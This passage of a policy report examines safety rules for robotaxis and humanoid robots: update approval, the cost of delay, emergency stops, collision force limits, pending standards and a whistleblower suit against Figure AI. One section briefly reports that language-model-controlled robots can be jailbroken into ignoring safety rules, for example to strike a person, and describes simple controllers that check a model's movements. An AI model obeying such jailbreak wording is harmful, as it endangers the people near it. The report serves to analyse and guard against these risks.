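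The department rejected a numerical target because the pilots will be too small to show whether a company has met it, and crash figures arrive too late for a decision about authorisation. The department is clearly right about serious crashes. At the average human rate in Waymo's benchmark, a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was better than human drivers. Twelve cars driving 1,000 miles a week each would take more than 20 years to cover that distance.

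The argument is weaker for injuries of any kind, because the same calculation gives about 800,000 miles, which a pilot of 200 cars could drive in a month. Nobody knows the crash rate of careful drivers, so the result would show only that the cars were better than average. The government could still use it as a condition for letting a fleet grow.

### Updates that outrun approval

Approval covers a design as it is at one moment, but the software may change every few weeks. If a company issues a release every six weeks and each review takes eight weeks, the authority will fall further behind with every release. Reviewing every update would also delay urgent repairs, such as Waymo's school bus fix.

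The usual response is to approve the company's process for making updates and review only the significant ones. That keeps reviews manageable, but someone has to decide which updates are significant. A company could in good faith have classed Waymo's August 2025 release, which caused the school bus fault, as routine.

Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring staged releases, with a report on infractions after the first stage. The British Act would allow such a condition. The draft principles leave the control of updates to such conditions, so whether Britain controls updates properly will depend on what the government writes in 2027.

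### The cost of waiting

The most serious objection is that delay leads to deaths. The department makes this argument against a higher standard, which it expects to slow authorisation and postpone the safety benefits.

As in RAND's model, the cost depends on whether a late start also delays later growth. About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year. If robotaxis did 0.1% of the country's driving in their first year and were 80% safer than human drivers, a year's delay would cost roughly one life:

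1,600 × 0.001 × 0.8 ≈ 1.3

But if growth is also delayed by a year, Britain instead loses a year of the mature industry's benefits. If driverless cars did half of all driving, that would be 1,600 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 640 lives.

The harm from a one-year delay is probably much closer to the lower figure, because Britain can import technology that companies go on improving in America and China. That argument would fail if every country waited, and it doesn't excuse delays that produce no evidence about safety, such as months spent waiting for TfL to publish its guidance. A small driverless pilot with strict reporting would take little time and give the authorities evidence to judge. Britain's permits already allow one, but the government should bring the candour offences into force before the pilot starts.

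## Humanoid robots working near people

Robots in factories and warehouses come under machinery law and a separate set of safety standards, rather than vehicle approval. Engineers wrote these standards mainly for robot arms bolted to the floor. Several companies now want to put humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape and often two legs, into the same workplaces and eventually into homes.

### Four ways to protect people from a robot arm

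The oldest protection is a fence with a gate that stops the robot arm when somebody opens it. A light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, stops the arm when somebody breaks a beam. Speed and separation monitoring lets people come closer. Scanners or cameras track how far away they are, and the robot slows down and then stops as they approach. Force limiting allows contact but keeps the robot slow enough that a collision should not hurt. An emergency stop backs up all of these methods, and in its simplest form it cuts the power to the motors.

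The force limits come from a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, adopted them unchanged in its 2025 revision. The revision also moved away from the idea of a "collaborative robot". Companies can now design and validate a particular application as collaborative, but not the robot itself, because an arm that is harmless holding a foam block may be dangerous holding a knife. This is awkward for humanoid makers, who want to sell one machine for every task.

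Engineers can calculate how reliable an ordinary emergency stop is. For one Siemens design, the button, the safety controller and the two switches that cut the power together fail dangerously about once in 136 million hours.

### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

A typical robot arm that loses power stays where it is, because brakes hold its joints. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only because its software keeps adjusting its legs. Cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap".

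Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a conventional safety system for a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. The robot carried one-inch cubes between two workstations in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain guarding the open side. When someone crossed the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stand still. The robot also had to stand still if it lost the connection.

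Existing methods can assess everything that happens until that order is sent. After that, the robot's balancing software takes the place of the two power switches, and nobody has established how often that software fails. The robot's onboard computer is ordinary commercial hardware with no safety rating.

The balancing software also determines how far away people have to be. The standard formula for placing a light curtain is

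S = KT + C

where S is the distance from the curtain to the hazard, K is a person's assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, T is the total stopping time and C allows for someone reaching through the beams. Detecting the person and sending the order take about 0.1 seconds at most, which accounts for only 16 centimetres. The robot then needs up to a second to come to a standstill. With a total of 1.1 seconds, S is about 1.8 metres even before adding C, which is more than the short side of the cell. If the robot happens to be walking towards the curtain at half a metre per second, that adds up to another half a metre.

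A sudden halt can tip a humanoid robot over, so stopping more abruptly is not necessarily safer. If one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put it down before it can stand still.

Ding and colleagues broke the wireless link in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. The researchers do not claim that the whole system is certifiable.

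Existing stop categories don't fit humanoid robots well either. In Category 0 the machine loses power at once, in Category 1 it brakes under power and then switches off, and in Category 2 it stops but keeps its power on. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's stop to Category 1, but the robot needs power to remain standing, which looks more like Category 2. The rules for emergency stops accept only Categories 0 and 1.

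### Stopping at the wrong moment

A humanoid's ability to stop safely also depends on what it is doing. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave a G1 the task of taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. A separate program, which could be triggered at any moment, was meant to stop the robot in a standing pose. The researchers triggered the stop in simulation at different moments from many runs of the task and recorded whether the robot fell or hit anything.

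Stops triggered at evenly sampled moments went wrong about 28% of the time. Usually the robot's legs stayed still but its upper body hit something, because the stopping program had no information about the robot's surroundings. A stop that works in an empty room can therefore be unsafe next to a conveyor or a person.

Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise these moments in advance, focusing the simulations on the kinds of moment it had been getting wrong. With about 7,300 examples, it recognised 88% of unsafe moments in simulation, compared with 78% for a network trained on a similar number of evenly spaced examples. On data from five new runs of the real robot, it recognised 94% of unsafe moments but only 70% of safe ones, so a robot that acted on every warning would keep interrupting its work. The network also did worse on a grippier floor, recognising 75% of unsafe moments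 in simulation, down from 89%.

In simulation, a stricter threshold raised the network's recognition of unsafe moments above 99%, but the network misjudged 38% of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that this meets SIL 2, the second of four reliability levels in industrial safety, but the share of simulated moments classified correctly does not establish that. For a safety function in constant use, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, including failures of sensors and computers. Three of the Siemens researchers who worked on the network also worked on the later cell study, which concludes that such a monitor cannot support certification by itself.

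### A collision at walking pace

The published force limits rest largely on experiments at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 areas of the body in 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. These are pain limits, so exceeding one does not necessarily injure a person. The chest limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14 kg load, and it doubles to 280 newtons for contacts shorter than half a second.

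The standard model treats the robot and the person as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the body's soft tissue. The peak force is

F = v√(μk), where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Here v is the speed of the collision, k is the stiffness of the spring, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part it hits. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the chest, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kg.

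Suppose a 60 kg humanoid carrying a 10 kg box walks into someone at 1 metre per second. The specification counts half of the robot's moving mass plus its load, so m_R is 40 kg and μ is 20 kg. The force is

1 × √(20 × 25,000) ≈ 707 newtons

This is two and a half times the limit for a short contact. To stay within the limit, the robot could walk no faster than 0.4 metres per second, about a quarter of the walking speed assumed for people. If the person had their back to a wall and could not move away, the limit for lasting contact would reduce the robot's maximum speed to 0.14 metres per second.

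The rule of counting half the mass was meant for robot arms. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments showing that it is often too cautious even for those, and in some positions not cautious enough. Counting the humanoid's full mass instead makes little difference here, lowering the first speed limit from 0.4 to 0.35 metres per second. The contact area matters more, because the same force hurts more through a narrow edge than through a flat palm. The limits are also based on healthy adults, which is a serious gap for a robot meant to help frail people at home.

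A fall is much worse, and making a humanoid walk slowly does not protect anyone from it. Suppose the same robot, without the box, is 1.7 metres tall and topples like a rigid pole, and its head hits someone's chest after it has tipped 30 degrees. The head is then moving at about 2.6 metres per second, and the same formula gives a force of about 1,500 newtons, more than five times the limit for a short contact. The model is crude at such high forces, but the gap is too large for that to change the conclusion.

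Research on gentler falls has mostly aimed to protect the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a controller that makes a falling humanoid turn and put out an arm to shield its head and hands. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, it cut the peak contact force by 68% compared with the robot's normal controller. Nobody has shown that the force on a person's chest would fall by as much, and even if it did, the force in the example would still be about 470 newtons. A robot that puts out an arm to break its fall could also hit a bystander with the arm.

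*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports real falls by a padded, life-size humanoid after slips, trips and power cuts. The robot still worked after every fall, and most contact pressures stayed below 10 megapascals. For comparison, the doubled chest limit is 2.8 megapascals when spread over one square centimetre. A person is softer than a floor, so the pressure on a chest would be lower than in these tests, but the experiment did not measure pressure on a chest.

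### Robots that take any instruction

Engineers used to program an industrial robot for a few tasks, and a safety assessor could check them one by one. Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Such a robot can attempt to "tidy the kitchen" even if nobody has assessed that task or the hundreds of smaller ones it includes. This conflicts with the approach of ISO 10218:2025, which requires someone to validate each application.

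Ordinary objects can also be dangerous when a robot handles them. A robot that gently hands a child a cup of bleach stays within every limit on speed and force. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives the milder example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it has not worked out that the glass will slide off. The paper also cites research showing that robots controlled by language models inherit the models' weakness to jailbreaking, in which carefully chosen wording gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Someone could use this to make a robot hit a person.

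These models can also be wrong without any sign of trouble. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a warehouse robot told to move to a pallet. Its map is out of date, so it plans a shortcut through an aisle that is no longer clear. The instruction is harmless and the model is confident, so a filter that looks for dangerous requests lets the instruction through. The motors also work normally, and the first sign of a fault may be the collision.

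### A simpler controller with the power to stop

The usual safeguard is a second, much simpler controller between the model and the motors. Like the trajectory check in Waymo's cars, it compares every proposed movement with fixed limits, here on speed, force and distance, and it can change or block the movement.

In Or's example, the robot is travelling at 1.2 metres per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react and can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the clear distance it needs is

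1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

If only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the controller blocks the movement. Its calculation doesn't use the model's confidence or the wording of the instruction, so neither can change the result. The rule is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. For some systems, they can prove mathematically that a robot that starts within its limits will stay within them, as long as the measurements and the model of its motion are accurate.

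That condition is hard to meet. If an outdated map shows three metres of clear floor where a worker is kneeling behind a pallet, the controller will approve the movement. A controller that uses the same camera as the model is not really independent of it, just as the two rain monitors behind one dirty pane of glass were not independent of each other. The controller also can only check what someone has expressed as a measurable limit. It can keep a cup moving slowly, but it can't tell that the cup contains bleach. Or, who runs a company in this field, wants further checks on whether the robot's information is reliable and whether the action is allowed in that place. These would help, but judging what is in the cup probably takes another learned model, which can also be wrong with high confidence.

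This solution works even less well for two-legged humanoids. When the simple controller blocks a movement, it can stop a wheeled robot by applying the brakes, but on a two-legged robot it has to hand over to the balancing software, which is complicated and often learned. Mounting a humanoid's upper body on a stable wheeled base avoids this problem but leaves the robot unable to climb stairs, which seems a good trade for a warehouse with flat floors.

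### The lawsuit against Figure

Because so much is still unproven, safety depends heavily on how a company treats its safety staff. On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid developer Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he alleges that Figure dismissed several of his concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

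Gruendel also says he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull", according to OODA Loop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*. According to Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing*, the complaint describes a malfunction that left a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. It also alleges that Figure showed prospective investors a safety plan, then weakened it after raising their money. Investors had valued Figure at $39 billion two months before the suit. Gruendel is asking for damages and a jury trial.

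Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. A complaint gives one side's account, not a court's findings.

The most striking claim, about skulls, would prove little even if it were true. Many industrial robots are strong enough to kill, and factories use them safely by keeping people away from them or limiting how they move. The important question is whether Figure had adequate controls for robots that would work near people.

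The allegation about the safety plan is more important and easier to check. Dated versions of the plan would show what changed, and a record of who approved each change and why would either support Gruendel or be Figure's best defence. Figure had a head of product safety, whereas Uber had no dedicated safety manager before its fatal crash. If Gruendel's account is right, the post achieved little because its holder could not insist on anything. No safety standard for balancing robots existed, so investors and customers had no outside benchmark for judging either version of the plan.

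### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Relevance to humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published | Covers industrial robots, but not the risks of walking |
| ISO 25785-1 | Draft | Will cover industrial robots that have to balance |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition published, revision close to approval in September | Covers service robots outside industry |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Sets legal requirements for machines sold in the EU |
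| Chinese mandatory standards | Nine proposed on 2 December | Would cover mechanical and electrical safety, data and ethics |

None of the most relevant standards currently fully covers a balancing robot in a factory. BSI, the British standards body, points out that ISO 10218 does not address mobility, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and that ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings.

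ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. Work on it began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so it should appear around mid-2028. By June 2026 a committee draft was out for consultation. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the standard to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. The standard therefore doesn't cover homes. It also excludes robots that a person steers remotely the whole time, although they are just as likely to fall on someone. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into particular applications.

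The EU's new Machinery Regulation will take effect before dedicated standards for humanoid robots are ready. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a trade guide that looked at five ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published. A company selling a walking humanoid in Europe in January will have to meet the legal requirements without a dedicated standard. The applicable standards also depend on how the customer uses the robot, so the same model may need a different assessment on a production line than in a hotel lobby.

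China's industry ministry is asking for comments, between 3 and 9 December, on plans to write nine mandatory standards, an earlier stage than the publicity suggests. The standard on ethics, which has attracted the most attention, would require humanoids to keep reminding people that they are robots, to have a single control that turns off their emotional mode and to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, according to Legal Daily's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The standards on mechanical safety and data recording, which Stan (2026) lists among the other eight in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, would probably do more to prevent injuries.

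Humanoid robots are being deployed before the standards for them are complete. The Chinese government wants to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, while a draft plan from August aims for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

### What to count instead of miles

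Miles travelled measure exposure to risk less well for humanoid robots than for cars, which are near other road users for much of the time they are moving. A humanoid can hurt someone while standing still, or walk all night through an empty warehouse without endangering anyone.

Injuries per hour near people would be a better measure than injuries per working hour, where "near" means close enough for the robot to reach or fall on someone. Suppose two companies each run their robots for 100,000 hours. The first company's robots spend 1,000 of those hours near people and injure one person, while the second's spend 50,000 hours near people and injure two. The first company has half the second's injury rate per working hour, but 25 times its rate per hour near people.

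Injuries should be rare, so regulators also need to count something more frequent. Falls are a good candidate because they are easy to recognise, and even a fall in an empty aisle is evidence of what could happen in a crowded one. Suppose a humanoid falls once in 1,000 hours and one in ten falls near people hits somebody. By the formula used earlier for deaths, it takes about 3,000 hours without a fall to show that falls are rarer than this, and about 30,000 hours near people without anyone being hit to show the same for falls that hit somebody. A fleet of 100 robots that each spend two hours a day near people would reach 3,000 hours in 15 days and 30,000 hours in 150 days.

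Contacts between robots and people are hard to count, because a handover involves intended contact and a robot may not register a light bump. Counting only unplanned contacts above a set force would help. It makes sense to measure mistakes with objects per task attempted, such as spills per 1,000 hot drinks carried, but a company could improve its figures by adding thousands of easy tasks, so regulators would need results for each type of task.

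None of these measures has an obvious human benchmark. Employers record injuries to their staff, but not how many hours each worker spends within reach of a colleague.

Data on incidents involving humanoids and people are limited. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, collected 126 events from 48 research papers, 15 demonstration reports and 63 online videos. In 18 of the events (14%) the robot fell onto a person, and in 15 an arm or torso struck someone. These shares partly reflect what people choose to film and publish. Without the number of hours the robots operated, they can't show how often such accidents happen.

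Wen's collection is more useful for showing how accidents develop. In about 73% of them, at least two warning signs, such as a slipping foot and a sudden twist of the torso, overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The robot in the Siemens cell took 0.5 to 1.3 seconds to stop, so a system that waited for the second sign might not stop it in time.

### New law or extended standards

In *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (NeurIPS 2025), Perlo and colleagues argue that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are insufficient for embodied AI. They call for mandatory testing and certification and for clearer liability rules. Their main technical reason is that current testing methods assume that a machine's behaviour stays the same, while embodied AI systems have a lot of autonomy and may keep learning.

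Others would rather build on what exists. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, wants American policymakers to favour voluntary, industry-led standards over binding regulation. Agility has an obvious commercial interest in this, but there is a good argument for extending existing rules. Fences, separation distances and force limits apply to humanoids as well as to robot arms, and Ding and colleagues could assess most of their safety system with established methods. They lacked evidence about the balancing software, which a new law would not have provided. If certification became mandatory tomorrow, regulators would have to either exclude every walking robot or approve some without a sound test.

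The two positions are closer than they look. Perlo and colleagues warn that the EU's AI Act and machinery rules already overlap in confusing ways, and that new policy that ignores existing frameworks could make safety worse. Machine safety certification also cannot address many of the risks they list, such as job losses and the concentration of power. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, recommends extending ISO 10218 for humanoids in warehouses and factories, but also says that simply extending current requirements "will not be enough".

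Extending the existing rules is the better course for factories, because employers can keep people out of reach of a falling robot until manufacturers know how often these robots fail to stop without falling. This would make humanoids less useful for a few years, but it would not require new science or legislation.

Perlo and colleagues' case is much stronger for robots in homes. Nobody can fence off a kitchen, the people in it may be small children or frail, and the robot will get instructions that no assessor has considered. ISO 25785-1 will not apply there, and limits on force do not address hazards like the cup of bleach. It would be reasonable to require an independent body to test these robots before sale, using tasks the maker has not seen in advance, even if the first tests were imperfect.

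Governments could also require makers to report injuries, falls and hours of operation near people, in workplaces and homes. Starting now, while humanoid fleets are still small, would avoid the gap in American robotaxi reporting, which leaves out miles driven.
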